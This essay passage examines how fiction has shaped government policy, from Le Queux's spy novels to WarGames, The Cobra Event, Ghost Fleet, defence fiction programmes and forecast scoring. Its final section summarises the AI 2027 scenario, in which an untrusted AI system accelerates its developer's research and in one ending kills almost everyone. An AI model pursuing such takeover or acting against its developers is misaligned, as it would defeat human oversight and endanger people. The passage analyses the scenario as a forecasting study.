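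In *Spies of the Kaiser* (1909), Le Queux turned from invasion to spies. He claimed that Germany had more than 5,000 agents in Britain, organised into fixed agents in each district, travelling agents who paid them, and a senior officer in London. The book has a fictional hero, but Le Queux insisted that it was based on facts and a file of "amazing documents". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on Le Queux still lists it as non-fiction.

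The publicity for the book also generated evidence for its claims. In February 1909 the Weekly News, which was about to serialise it, offered readers £10 for accounts of encounters with spies, and suggested that they might have seen photographs, charts or plans. Le Queux passed the replies to James Edmonds, who ran the War Office section responsible for catching foreign spies. Edmonds already believed in the threat, and he had a reason to want others to believe in it too, since his section had a staff of two and a budget of £200 a year, according to The Independent's *Early secret agents*.

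In March 1909 a government committee under Richard Haldane, the war secretary, met to consider foreign espionage in Britain. Edmonds was the main witness. He admitted that the police had never reported a case to the War Office, but he counted five alleged cases in 1907, 47 in 1908 and 24 in the first three months of 1909. Le Queux had supplied five of the 1909 cases himself. In one, a cyclist near Portsmouth had sworn in German when Le Queux's car nearly hit him. Another involved a Portsmouth hairdresser who was interested in naval gossip.

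These figures count reports, which can increase even if the number of spies does not. The jump from five to 47 came before *Spies of the Kaiser* and the newspaper's prize, so neither can explain it. Edmonds had taken over the section late in 1907, and a new head who was looking for German spies would naturally record more reports of them. *The Invasion of 1910* may have contributed by teaching people what to look for. The readers' letters mattered later, when the committee asked Edmonds for a list of all known cases. He afterwards confirmed that Le Queux's material had been essential for filling out a thin file.

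The committee concluded in July that "an extensive system of German espionage" existed and that Britain had no organisation to track it. The Secret Service Bureau opened in October with two officers, Vernon Kell and Mansfield Cumming. Its two halves became MI5, which catches spies in Britain, and MI6, which gathers intelligence abroad.

### How much the novels explain

Moran and Johnson write that Le Queux has a genuine claim to be the "father" of British intelligence. They then argue, more modestly, that without him the government might have taken months or perhaps years longer to see that it needed a professional service.

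Christopher Andrew (2009), in *Defend the Realm*, his authorised history of MI5, points to other influences on Edmonds, including the naval race with Germany and William Melville, a former head of the police Special Branch who investigated suspicious foreigners for the War Office. Melville had been reporting on German spies since 1905, before *The Invasion of 1910* appeared. In 1906 he thought he had found a group of them in Epping, but the police superintendent there laughed at him. Cambridge University Library's *Spy Fever* names politicians and journalists as well as novelists among those who heightened the fear, and adds that Britain knew little about Germany's real plans.

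A novel about spies in England is an especially poor explanation for the Bureau's foreign half. Two of the three tasks in the plan for the Bureau concerned intelligence from overseas: standing between the armed forces and foreigners with secrets to sell, and handling a permanent agent on the Continent. A government worried about German shipyards needed both, whether or not there were German spies in England.

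Historians also disagree about what Haldane believed. Moran and Johnson think Le Queux and his associates completely deceived officials, while Morrison thinks Haldane was giving way to political pressure. In July 1908 Haldane had told Parliament that there was not the slightest evidence of a large spy network. At the committee's first meeting, before it had seen any systematic evidence, he said it was quite clear that Germans were doing a great deal of reconnaissance. But in 1909 he also wrote to Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, that the stories reaching the War Office were "almost always ridiculous". He worried about them because a nervous public might not let the government send its new expeditionary force overseas when it was needed.

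Morrison's explanation fits the letter better. In his account, the novels influenced a minister who did not believe them, because the minister thought voters did. How many voters believed them is unknown. The historian Harry Wood, quoted by Strange History (2014), says we know who wrote and published the invasion stories and roughly how many copies sold, but very little about whether readers took them as warnings or entertainment. Melby argues that historians have underestimated how many readers enjoyed them as a spectacle. This uncertainty does not count against Morrison's explanation, because a minister can fear public opinion without having measured it.

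Experts rejected the other half of Le Queux's message, that Germany could invade. By 1905 an official inquiry had found a decisive invasion impossible. After the press campaigns the government reopened the question, and a new committee met 16 times in 1907 and 1908 and heard Roberts in person. It reached much the same conclusion. Britain did not adopt conscription until 1916, during the First World War.

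The two claims probably fared differently because officials could check only one. The Admiralty knew what ships an invasion would need and how the fleet would meet them. Nobody could say how many spies were in the country, because the agency Edmonds wanted to find out did not yet exist. This suggests that governments should be most careful with stories about threats they cannot measure.

### Whether the spies were real

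The army of 5,000 agents did not exist. Morrison cites the historian Thomas Boghardt, who found from German records that hardly any Germans living in Britain would agree to spy. Gustav Steinhauer, who ran German naval intelligence in Britain, had to recruit criminals, some straight out of prison. Moran and Johnson estimate that he had no more than 20 poorly trained agents, who mostly watched rivers and beaches.

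But the agency that a false story had helped to create did have some work to do, because a small network of agents existed. Andrew writes in *The establishment of the Secret Service Bureau*, a short history for MI5's website, that Kell discovered it after pursuing some false leads. Andrew considers the network a significant threat because of the naval race, while Boghardt thought most of the agents were almost useless.

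The false story also seems to have affected how the agency worked. In his first six months, Kell judged two Germans guilty because they drove regularly to the coast, and a third because of the way he held the reins of his carriage. The Bureau could not find evidence against William Klare, a real German agent, so it had someone offer him a report on torpedoes in a barber's shop and then had him arrested with it.

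Edmonds had also given the committee a draft of a new secrecy law. The Official Secrets Act of 1911 let courts convict people based on their conduct or "known character", without proof of any particular harmful act. It extended protection from military sites to railways, gasworks and waterworks, the kinds of targets that Le Queux's saboteurs attacked. According to Morrison, Parliament passed it without debate after being falsely assured that it contained no new principle. It remained in force, with amendments, until 2023.

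The charge that fiction changes the wrong things is therefore stronger here for the law and the methods than for the Bureau itself. *Scares, panics, and strategy* (Morgan-Owen, 2022) finds that some people at the time made the same charge about military strategy, because they thought Britain's preoccupation with passive defence was depriving it of credible plans for deterrence and attack. But novels were only one part of that preoccupation. An article on Oxford University Press's blog attributes the navy's anxiety to the shifting balance of power and to the North Sea, where a fleet without radar could not see over the horizon.

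### Three films and a novel

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager dials into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* recounts that President Ronald Reagan saw the film at Camp David on the weekend of its release. A few days later he asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether somebody could really break into the country's most sensitive computers. The answer, a week later, was that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security, NSDD-145.

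The official texts give other reasons. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), begins with advances in microelectronics and the growth of computing. Another version with the same title cites "the hostile intelligence threat". President Carter had already issued a policy on protecting telecommunications in 1977. An apparent early draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), has a catalogue date of 1 September 1983, three months after the film came out. If the date is right, officials either wrote a text very quickly in response to Reagan's question or were already working on one.

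GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony by Congress's auditors, found the directive broadly in line with what a House subcommittee had recommended. The subcommittee had opened its hearings on the subject in September 1983 with a clip from *WarGames*, so its recommendations may have been a second route by which the film influenced the directive, rather than a separate pressure in the same direction.

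The threat of computer break-ins was real. In the summer of 1983, the FBI tracked down a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. The government's response was more questionable, because the presidential directive NSDD-145 gave the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, a role in protecting civilian computers. In 1987 Congress passed a law that gave most of that role to a civilian agency.

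Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, in October 1983, more than a month before its broadcast. He wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed", and that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. The entry is unusually direct evidence of how a president reacted to a story, but weak evidence that the story changed policy. The first new American missiles reached West Germany within days of the broadcast. The 1987 treaty that abolished such missiles followed a proposal Reagan had made in 1981.

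Reagan took a softer tone towards the Soviet Union in a speech in January 1984. *The Day After* may have contributed to this, but by then he had also sat through a sobering briefing on American plans for nuclear war, and a NATO exercise in November 1983 had alarmed some Soviet officials. A popular story says that Reagan sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram crediting the film with a part in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but Meyer later called the story a myth.

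Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997) is about a man who releases a genetically engineered virus in New York. According to *Germs* (2001), by the journalists Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad, President Bill Clinton read the novel and asked officials and scientists how plausible it was. In April 1998 he met a group of outside experts. In May he announced that the government would stockpile medicines and vaccines, and then asked Congress for almost $300 million more for defence against biological attacks.

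Many real events also gave Clinton reason to worry about chemical and biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Iraq admitted that year that it had made biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a defector who had helped run the Soviet Union's enormous germ-warfare programme, was beginning to describe it in public. The novel probably gave Clinton a reason to ask his questions sooner and more insistently.

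The 2001 anthrax attack was simpler than the one Preston imagined. Somebody mailed letters containing anthrax, and five people died. The stockpile supplied antibiotics to people who might have breathed in the spores. It was useful against a different attack because Clinton had responded to Preston's very specific plot with a fairly general measure.

The main evidence that *Contagion* (2011), a film about a pandemic, influenced British vaccine purchasing is the account of Matt Hancock, health secretary during the coronavirus pandemic. He said in a radio interview in February 2021 that the film had shown him that the greatest strain would come after scientists had a vaccine, when people argued about who should get it first. He said he had therefore insisted on ordering enough for every adult, but that the film was not his main source of advice.

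Britain had a good reason to order many doses regardless of the film, because nobody knew in 2020 which vaccines would work. Canada and the European Union also ordered far more doses than they had people. Ministers are most inclined to play up their own foresight when explaining a success, as Hancock was. Still, the lesson he says he took from the film was sensible, and the filmmakers had consulted epidemiologists.

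### The claims for *Ghost Fleet*

Singer and Cole have claimed, according to New Lines Magazine, that *Ghost Fleet*, their novel about a war with China, prompted three government investigations into military vulnerabilities, changes in training programmes, testimony before Congress, and a $3.6 billion programme of unmanned ships named after the book.

The testimony is the easiest to confirm. Singer testified at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on the future of warfare in November 2015, a few months after the novel came out. But he had written about that subject for years, so the committee might well have invited him even without the novel.

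The ships exist too. The Pentagon and the navy ran a project called Ghost Fleet Overlord, which converted commercial vessels to sail with little or no crew. The name is weak evidence that the novel inspired the project, however, because "ghost fleet" was already a nickname for the navy's mothballed reserve ships, from which the novel takes its title. The Pentagon's research agency had also started work on an unmanned ship that could track submarines in 2010, five years before the book appeared. At most, the novel seems to have given a name and some publicity to something the armed forces already wanted. In its budget plans of March 2019, the navy wanted $2.7 billion over five years for ten large unmanned ships, so the figure of $3.6 billion must include other things or come from a different plan.

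The three investigations would be the most impressive effect, because an investigation can find weaknesses that nobody knew about. New Lines Magazine's account of the claim doesn't identify the bodies that investigated or their reports. Reports by government auditors and inspectors usually explain who asked for the work and why, so a mention of the novel in one of them would be strong evidence. Without that, the claim depends on two authors who also sell the method. The claim about training programmes has the same weakness, and dated syllabuses from before and after the book would show what changed.

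### How a threat story could fulfil itself

A story can influence a government without making the event it describes any more likely. Two scholars have described what happens between the story and the event but reach opposite conclusions about the purpose of such stories.

In *Beyond Risk* (2008), the political scientist Marieke de Goede uses the media scholar Richard Grusin's term "premediation" for the practice of imagining and depicting many possible disasters before they happen. She argues that imagining these disasters makes action in the present seem reasonable, even if none of them is likely or ever happens. The action can be surveillance, an arrest or a war, and it has real victims whether or not the disaster comes. The Le Queux case is an example, because it led to a secrecy law and ruined reputations even though the 5,000 spies did not exist.

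Thomas Michaud, who studies the French programme, argues in *The French army's Red Team program* that its stories aim to prevent what they depict. He writes that an imaginary technology can be "performative", meaning that the army reads about it and builds it, while the preventive or "dysperformative" part is mainly the setting as a whole. One scenario can therefore have both effects, which is a problem if the technology is what frightens a rival.

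De Goede and Michaud agree that the stories affect the present, and a government could attempt what Michaud describes but produce what de Goede fears. *Contagion* is the most promising example of prevention among the cases above, because Hancock named both the danger and the purchase he made to avoid it. But nobody can say how bad the argument over British vaccines would have been if he had never seen the film.

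Stories about threats most familiarly fulfil themselves through an arms race. A rival sees the new weapons but not the motive for them, and each side takes the other's purchases as proof that the story was right. Two British leaders feared something like this from Le Queux. Henry Campbell-Bannerman, the prime minister, suggested in 1906 that the serial risked inciting war with Germany. Haldane wrote in 1909 that the public's belief that "Germany is the enemy" was making relations increasingly difficult to improve. In a German writer's abridged translation of the novel, Germany wins.

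The dates do not support the idea that Le Queux caused the naval race. Germany began its naval expansion with laws passed in 1898 and 1900, when the villains in his fiction were still French. Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, the battleship that made the race more dangerous, a month before his serial began. He may have made Anglo-German hostility somewhat worse. The German landing in England that he depicted never took place, and the war of 1914 began with a crisis in the Balkans.

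Budgets can also prolong belief in a threat. Once a danger has its own office, the people who work there and the firms that supply them have a reason to keep finding it. Edmonds wanted more money before the Bureau existed, and once it did, Kell's job was to find spies. Less often, a budget could create a real threat, if the defenders supplied the means of attack. This may have happened in 2001. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax had come from. The laboratory was decades older than *The Cobra Event*, so the novel was not the reason it existed.

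Erskine Childers's *The Riddle of the Sands* (1903) came closer to bringing about what it described, though on a tiny scale. In the novel, two English yachtsmen sail among the Frisian Islands, off the German coast, and uncover a plan to invade England. Naval intelligence sent experts to inspect the coast, and they found that troops could not embark there secretly, but the novel still made officials interested in the islands. In 1906 an adviser to the Admiralty asked Childers for information, and Childers handed over his charts. The War Office then asked him where British troops could land. In 1910 the Admiralty sent two officers to spy on the same coast, and the Germans caught them. One officer, Vivian Brandon, told the court he had read the novel three times. The book seems to have helped bring real English spies to the waters where Childers had imagined them, although a navy preparing for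 war with Germany might have sent them anyway.

Attackers can also take ideas from warnings meant to prevent attacks. The clearest evidence is a 1999 memo on biological and chemical weapons by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. The journalist Alan Cullison found it on a computer he bought in Kabul after the Taliban fled in 2001. Al-Zawahiri wrote that his side had become aware of these weapons only when the enemy drew attention to them by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. American officials had been giving such warnings for several years, including some that Clinton gave after reading *The Cobra Event*, but nothing connects the memo to the novel. Al-Qaeda later started an anthrax project in Afghanistan, which never produced a weapon.

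## Whether anyone has checked the track record

Measuring how often stories give governments good advice would require a record of misses as well as hits. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, write that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts and so do not know how good those forecasts are. A fiction programme meant to supplement their analysis is therefore no worse in this respect if it also keeps no record.

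### What the programmes report

Emmanuel Chiva promised the French parliament that his agency would evaluate Red Team Défense after its third season, which ended in June 2023. The defence ministry classifies some of the programme's scenarios and could easily classify a review of them too. The lack of published scores therefore doesn't show that nobody kept any, but outsiders can't credit the programme for scores they haven't seen.

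Most public claims about the programmes' track record come from people who run them or write for them. This is also true of claims about Germany's Project Cassandra, which searched existing novels for signs of coming wars.

| Programme | Reported achievement | Who reports it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Team Défense (France) | Interested senior officers in neglected subjects, and prompted one funded study | Foresight staff, and Chiva | Interviews by Fayet and Férey, and Chiva's testimony |
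| SIGMA (United States) | Helped managers think more broadly about their projects | Rolf Dietrich, a research official at DHS | His own impression |
| *Automated Valor* (Britain) | Explains research on future land warfare through one soldier's experience | Cole and Singer, one of whom wrote it | Their description of the story |
| Project Cassandra (Germany) | Shows "potentials" for conflict | The project's staff | Their description of the method |

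None of these claims is backed by figures. The French evidence is the best of the four because Fayet and Férey don't work for the programme, but the remark that the programme had "opened the chakras" of the hierarchy comes from a single interview at the army's doctrine centre in July 2022.

Roussié and colleagues, who help to run the French programme, say that its whole value lies in drawing attention to neglected issues. Their example is climate change, and they cite a report on climate and the armed forces commissioned by the ministry's strategy directorate. The report came out in January 2021, a month after the programme showed its first scenarios to the public and about four months after the minister presented a new energy strategy for the armed forces. These dates suggest that parts of the ministry were already working on the subject, although the scenarios may have brought it to other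 officers' attention.

Fayet and Férey also describe an American exercise with a much clearer result. In 1997 the National Security Agency told some of its staff to attack the Pentagon's networks, and they broke in within four days. A presidential directive the next year listed cyberattacks among the threats to the country. Organisers can't reinterpret the result of an exercise like this, because it is clear whether the attackers got in.

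Project Cassandra had the most testable idea of the four programmes. Jürgen Wertheimer, a professor of literature at the University of Tübingen, led the project, working on it for the German defence ministry for three years. The researchers studied novels from conflict-prone regions and how people there received them. They hypothesised that a conflict is visible in literature years before the violence starts.

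Accounts differ on what the project promised. According to a press account that Riemens (2021) posted to the mailing list nettime, the researchers were going to help the ministry predict the future. The Global Ethic Institute, the ministry's partner, says the researchers were developing a predictive model to identify potential violent conflicts over three to five years. But the project's own staff write that "Literature is not clairvoyance" and that they show potentials rather than predict events.

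Whether anyone can check the project depends on which of these descriptions is used. Forecasts three to five years ahead can be wrong. The period covered by the last warnings from the ministry's three years would have ended by early 2026, so a dated list of the warnings could be scored now. A claim that a country has the potential for conflict is almost impossible to get wrong, because most countries have some.

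Wertheimer's *Literature as a seismograph for crisis* discusses the Cassandra project's work in connection with the war in Ukraine. To count the war as a successful prediction, an evaluator would need a warning from before the February 2022 invasion and a list of the other countries the project had warned about. Elsewhere, Wertheimer explains that the name Cassandra stands for people's inability or unwillingness to take accurate warnings seriously. But officials can't tell in advance which warnings are accurate, as was the case before Pearl Harbor.

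### How many hits luck produces

Suppose a ministry's stories contain 200 separate elements, such as a weapon, an alliance or a kind of attack, and each has a 5% chance of coming true within 20 years, whatever the writers knew. The expected number of hits is 200 × 0.05 = 10. If the elements are independent, the chance of at least five hits is about 97%. Newspapers could write an admiring article about ten hits, and they are unlikely to cover the 190 misses.

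If a story has 200 elements and each has a 5% chance of coming true by luck, 17 or more would come true only about 2% of the time, so a total that high would deserve attention. But I made up the 5%. If the chance were really 10%, writers with no foresight would average 20 hits. Nobody can work out the right figure from the story afterwards, because an event that has happened tends to look as if it had always been likely.

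Choosing an author after seeing the results makes it easier to mistake luck for foresight. Suppose ten authors each write 200 story elements, and each element has a 5% chance of coming true by luck. Each author would average ten hits, but the chance that at least one gets 15 or more is about 56%. Officials will probably invite that author to their next conference. Elements of the same story also tend to come true together, which leaves the average at ten but makes unusually high and low totals more common.

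Searching novels for coming wars can produce some correct predictions by chance. Suppose readers use novels to flag 20 of 100 countries as at risk, and war breaks out in ten of the 100 over the next five years. Flags handed out at random would catch two of the ten wars on average. The readers could then present two apparent successes and leave out the 18 flagged countries that stayed at peace.

### Obstacles to keeping score

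Intelligence analysts have long objected to having their forecasts scored, for many of the same reasons a fiction programme might give. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (2010), Lehner, Michelson and Adelman listed and tried to answer the objections they had heard from American analysts.

Secrecy limits who can score scenarios, but it doesn't prevent scoring. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) published scores for 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports, with sensitive details removed from the few examples it quoted. A ministry could do the same with classified scenarios, though outsiders would inevitably have to trust the graders.

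Long-range claims are harder to check. Nobody can score a claim about 2060 until then, when the officials who commissioned it will have retired. However, a story about 2060 usually depends on earlier events. In the French scenario about floating cities, ecological disasters accumulate during the 2030s, so graders could check the first steps long before the last. Success with the early steps would be only weak evidence about the later ones. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) note in *Judging political judgment*, their reply to Mandel and Barnes, that the experts in Tetlock's earlier research did worst on long-term forecasts, often five years or more ahead.

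Forecasters can mostly avoid vague claims, and graders can sometimes put a number on a vague probability afterwards. Lehner and colleagues had five people read an American intelligence estimate which said that outside actors were "not likely" to be a major driver of violence in Iraq. Their interpretations ranged from a 70% to an 85% chance that outsiders would not be a major driver. A grader can use interpretations that agree this closely, but wide disagreement would mean that the statement told readers little. A vaguely described outcome is harder to fix afterwards. One expert later judged this forecast false, and another couldn't say what "major driver" meant.

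Fiction is even vaguer, because a plot doesn't indicate how likely its events are, even in loose terms such as "not likely". A ministry can ask the writers which parts of a story they expect to happen and how confident they are. If they say they expect none of it, a later resemblance shouldn't count as a successful prediction.

A new programme can include a comparison group from the start, but it is too late to add one to an old programme. Nobody can now find out exactly what a group of ordinary analysts would have written in 2019 with the French writers' budget. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) offers a precedent for comparing methods on the same events. It compared experts' reports with a prediction market, in which people trade on what they think will happen. Readers had to infer probabilities from the reports, and these correlated strongly with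 the readers' own forecasts. The scores may therefore partly reflect the readers' forecasting ability, which is a good reason to get probabilities directly from the people who make the claims.

Warnings that prevent what they describe can't be judged one at a time, but Lehner and colleagues suggest assessing many forecasts together. Graders would sort the forecasts into three groups, those that clearly affected events, those that may have, and those that clearly did not, and then compare the groups' accuracy.

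Suppose a ministry receives 60 warnings, each with a stated probability of 20%, and acts on half of them. If six of the 30 ignored events happen but only one of the others does, this is some evidence that acting helped. It isn't conclusive, because officials may have acted on the dangers that were easiest to prevent or least likely to occur. Lehner and colleagues saw no sign of this effect in their small sample. They also point out that a warning about an unlikely event is not wrong just because the event doesn't happen. If a programme gives 50 warnings at 10% each, about 45 of the events should not happen.

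The last obstacle is that supporters often define success as stimulating thought. A ministry can avoid this problem by recording what officials think before and after they read a story. Asking them only afterwards is much less reliable. Tetlock found that political analysts remembered the probabilities they had given as 10 to 15 percentage points closer to what happened than they had been. An officer who had always worried about drones may sincerely credit a story with the idea, while another may forget that they got the idea from a story.

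The lack of a track record doesn't show that a method fails. Lehner and colleagues had expected analysts to overestimate their own accuracy. They then scored 144 forecasts from eight private-company documents and two declassified American intelligence estimates. Experts who had not seen the forecasts judged what had happened. Of the 34 events that readers had taken to be about 80% likely, 28 (82%) occurred. The forecasts were slightly overconfident overall, but far better than the researchers had predicted.

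### Grading science fiction writers

Writers' predictions can be scored too. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky describes a project he commissioned from the research group Arb. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and sceptics asked how well earlier thinkers had predicted the future. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their fiction rather than for being right.

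Arb collected 475 files covering about a third of the three authors' non-fiction. Its researchers searched these for predictions about technology and its effects, and worked with contractors to mark each one as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend to base it on. The results below are for predictions at least 30 years ahead, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

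| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct, ignoring ambiguous ones | Share correct among difficult ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Karnofsky finds Asimov's record of predictions impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the surface.

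He acknowledges that there is no benchmark for a good score. The difficulty ratings can't serve as one, because Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on the difficult predictions than on the rest. That could be luck, since they made only 21 and 24 difficult predictions respectively. Or the ratings may not reflect how hard a prediction was to get right, since the raters were judging decades later what had once seemed obvious. Counting ambiguous predictions as misses would also lower the three writers' scores to 35%, 40% and 28%.

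Individual grades were also open to dispute, and Arb offered to pay readers for corrections. Heinlein had predicted that a continental radar network under an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and a grader marked this correct because of autopilots. After a reader objected, Arb agreed to change the grade to ambiguous, though the reader thought the prediction was wrong.

Arb scored what writers said they expected and took no predictions from their fiction. Heinlein could set a story on a lunar colony without expecting one by any particular date. The study is therefore more relevant to SIGMA, whose members gave officials their opinions, than to a ministry that commissions stories. It had no comparison group of engineers or civil servants from the same period, so it can't show that writing fiction made anybody a better forecaster.

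The inventor Ray Kurzweil's measured accuracy depends heavily on who grades him. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote that 127 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions (86%) had been correct or essentially correct. Luu, who graded several well-known futurists, checked the list of predictions that Diamandis cited and got 7%. Karnofsky mentions two other assessments of Kurzweil, which used different lists. In one, about as many of his predictions for 2009 were true as false, and in the other, 52% of those for 2019 were flatly false. Agreeing beforehand on a written standard for a correct prediction would have removed much of this disagreement.

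A high score isn't necessarily impressive either. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mostly for conservative predictions and for betting against other people's rash ones. In most countries, a novelist could match that score by predicting no invasion this year, but that prediction wouldn't help a ministry looking for threats it hasn't considered.

### Grading warnings and intelligence forecasts

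Conservation scientists have checked a list like those governments want from novelists. In 2009 a team chose 15 little-known issues that might significantly affect global biodiversity. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) tracked those issues through the scientific literature and the news. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. Twelve conservation organisations had also become more aware of most of the issues and more involved in them.

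Eleven of the 15 issues had at least moderate effects, which is a good result for topics that few people knew about. But the team was reviewing its own list and had no other list to compare it with. The organisations might also have learned about microplastics from newspapers without the scan.

The scan cost no more than £9,000 a year, according to The Applied Ecologist's Blog's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019). The French programme's budget was more than two million euros, although it also paid for stories, illustrations and videos. The scientists found that specific issues, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic, had been more successful than vague ones. This doesn't contradict the warning that detail makes a story less probable, because the lionfish issue is specific enough to act on but is still a single claim rather than a plot with many steps.

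Mandel and Barnes did the most rigorous of these checks. They studied reports that 15 Canadian government analysts wrote about the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. The reports contained 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. The analysts gave 1,943 of these a numerical probability, which appeared only in the internal versions. Two experts from outside the analysts' division judged the outcomes, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both graded. Mandel and Barnes excluded ambiguous outcomes and a few other cases, which left 1,514 forecasts.

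In 94% of the forecasts, the analysts gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. The published figures imply that always predicting the more common outcome, whether that was "it happened" or "it didn't", would have been right only about 60% of the time. Mandel and Barnes also used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, so a perfect score is 0. The analysts scored 0.074, while giving every event the same probability, equal to how often the events happened overall, would have scored 0.24.

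The forecasts were also too cautious. Events the analysts called 75% likely happened more often than that. Moving each forecast to a more extreme point on the unit's own scale, for example from 75% to 90%, cut the typical error in the probabilities from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to copy this adjustment without studying their own forecasts first.

Tetlock and Mellers accept that the analysts did well but doubt that the questions were hard. About 96% of the forecasts covered less than a year, and experts rated their difficulty only after the outcomes were known. More than half of the forecasts were almost perfect, which could mean that the answers were fairly obvious. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 could be coded, and found no support for the idea that the analysts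 did well mainly because the topics were easy. The analysts did as well on their reports' key judgements as on forecasts in general.

Tetlock and Mellers also object that an analyst whose only mistake is failing to predict a world war can still get an excellent Brier score. This objection matters more for imagined disasters, because a fiction programme might score poorly on most subjects but give one warning that saves thousands of lives. An evaluation that counted every claim equally would not reflect the value of that warning.

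### An evaluation that a ministry could run

A ministry could avoid most of these problems by planning the evaluation before it hires any writers. Its own analysts would list the threats they already anticipate, and someone outside the programme would keep a dated copy. The ministry could later compare the writers' ideas with this list to see which were new.

Next, the ministry would give the same subjects to two teams, one of novelists and one of analysts, with equal time, money and access to experts. Otherwise the novelists might do well only because they had six months and a team of academics. The analysts should be as experienced as those who normally do this work, and neither team should see the other's drafts.

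People outside both teams would then turn each scenario into claims that can be judged right or wrong by a fixed date. *Automated Valor*, for instance, raises the possibility that NATO will end. That would be hard to grade before about 2040, but a grader could check at the end of 2030 whether any member had given formal notice of leaving. Each team would state a probability for every claim from both teams' scenarios, so neither could look good by choosing easy questions. The ministry would also mark in advance the claims that would matter most if they came true.

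Independent graders would decide what happened, without seeing the probabilities or knowing which team had proposed the claim. Two graders should grade at least some of the same claims, as in the Canadian study, so that readers can see how often they disagree. The results should include every claim and list separately those missing from the ministry's original list, so that a team can get credit for being both original and right.

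The ministry would need a lot of claims to compare the teams. Suppose each team proposes 200 new ones, and ten of the analysts' claims come true but 20 of the novelists' do. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about 6% of the time. Two or three successes in a programme with six scenarios therefore can't show which team is better. To collect enough claims, several governments could pool their results, or one could continue the comparison for several years.

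Supporters promise more than accuracy, so the ministry should also keep a log of decisions. Each entry would give the date, the official responsible, what they had planned to do, what they did instead, and which scenario changed their mind. Officials should write it at the time, because their memories will later shift to fit what happened. The ministry would need the same log for the analysts' scenarios, since a well-written report can also change a decision. After a few years, reviewers could use the entries to check whether the new radio, law or stockpile had been useful, including in emergencies that neither team had imagined.

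## AI scenarios written as stories, and how they have scored

Forecasters usually begin by counting how often something similar has happened, but they have no past cases of an AI system taking over the research of the company that built it. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that neither knowledge of AI nor skill in forecasting yields reliable predictions in this field, and recommends also testing strategies against several plausible futures.

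Some people write AI scenarios as stories because writing a story exposes gaps. They have to decide which official acts, in which month, and what the companies do next, whereas in an essay they could write only that the government will step in.

The best-known AI story makes numerical predictions with dates, and its authors have graded them in public. No ministry is known to have done the same with the fiction it commissioned.

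### *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit run by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* online on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in livelier prose.

The plot follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AIs to speed up its own research. Each generation of AI helps to design the next, while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, stays close behind. By the autumn of 2027, the newest system, Agent-4, makes OpenBrain's research 50 times faster, but the company doesn't know whether it can trust Agent-4. The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a safer system, leaving a small committee with enormous power.

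Five background papers support the plot with estimates of how fast computing power will grow, when AI will outperform the best programmers, how fast progress will be after that, what goals AIs might acquire, and how secure AI companies are. The text also has many footnotes and expandable boxes. The early chapters would qualify as FICINT under Cole and Singer's rules, but Agent-4 might not qualify, because critics deny that anything like it is in development.

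Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read "AI 2027". In the same interview, he worried that if the United States paused AI development, China might not. "AI 2027" depicts that race as leading to catastrophe, so a powerful reader can evidently finish the story and still view the race much as he might have before.

### The critics, and the year in the title

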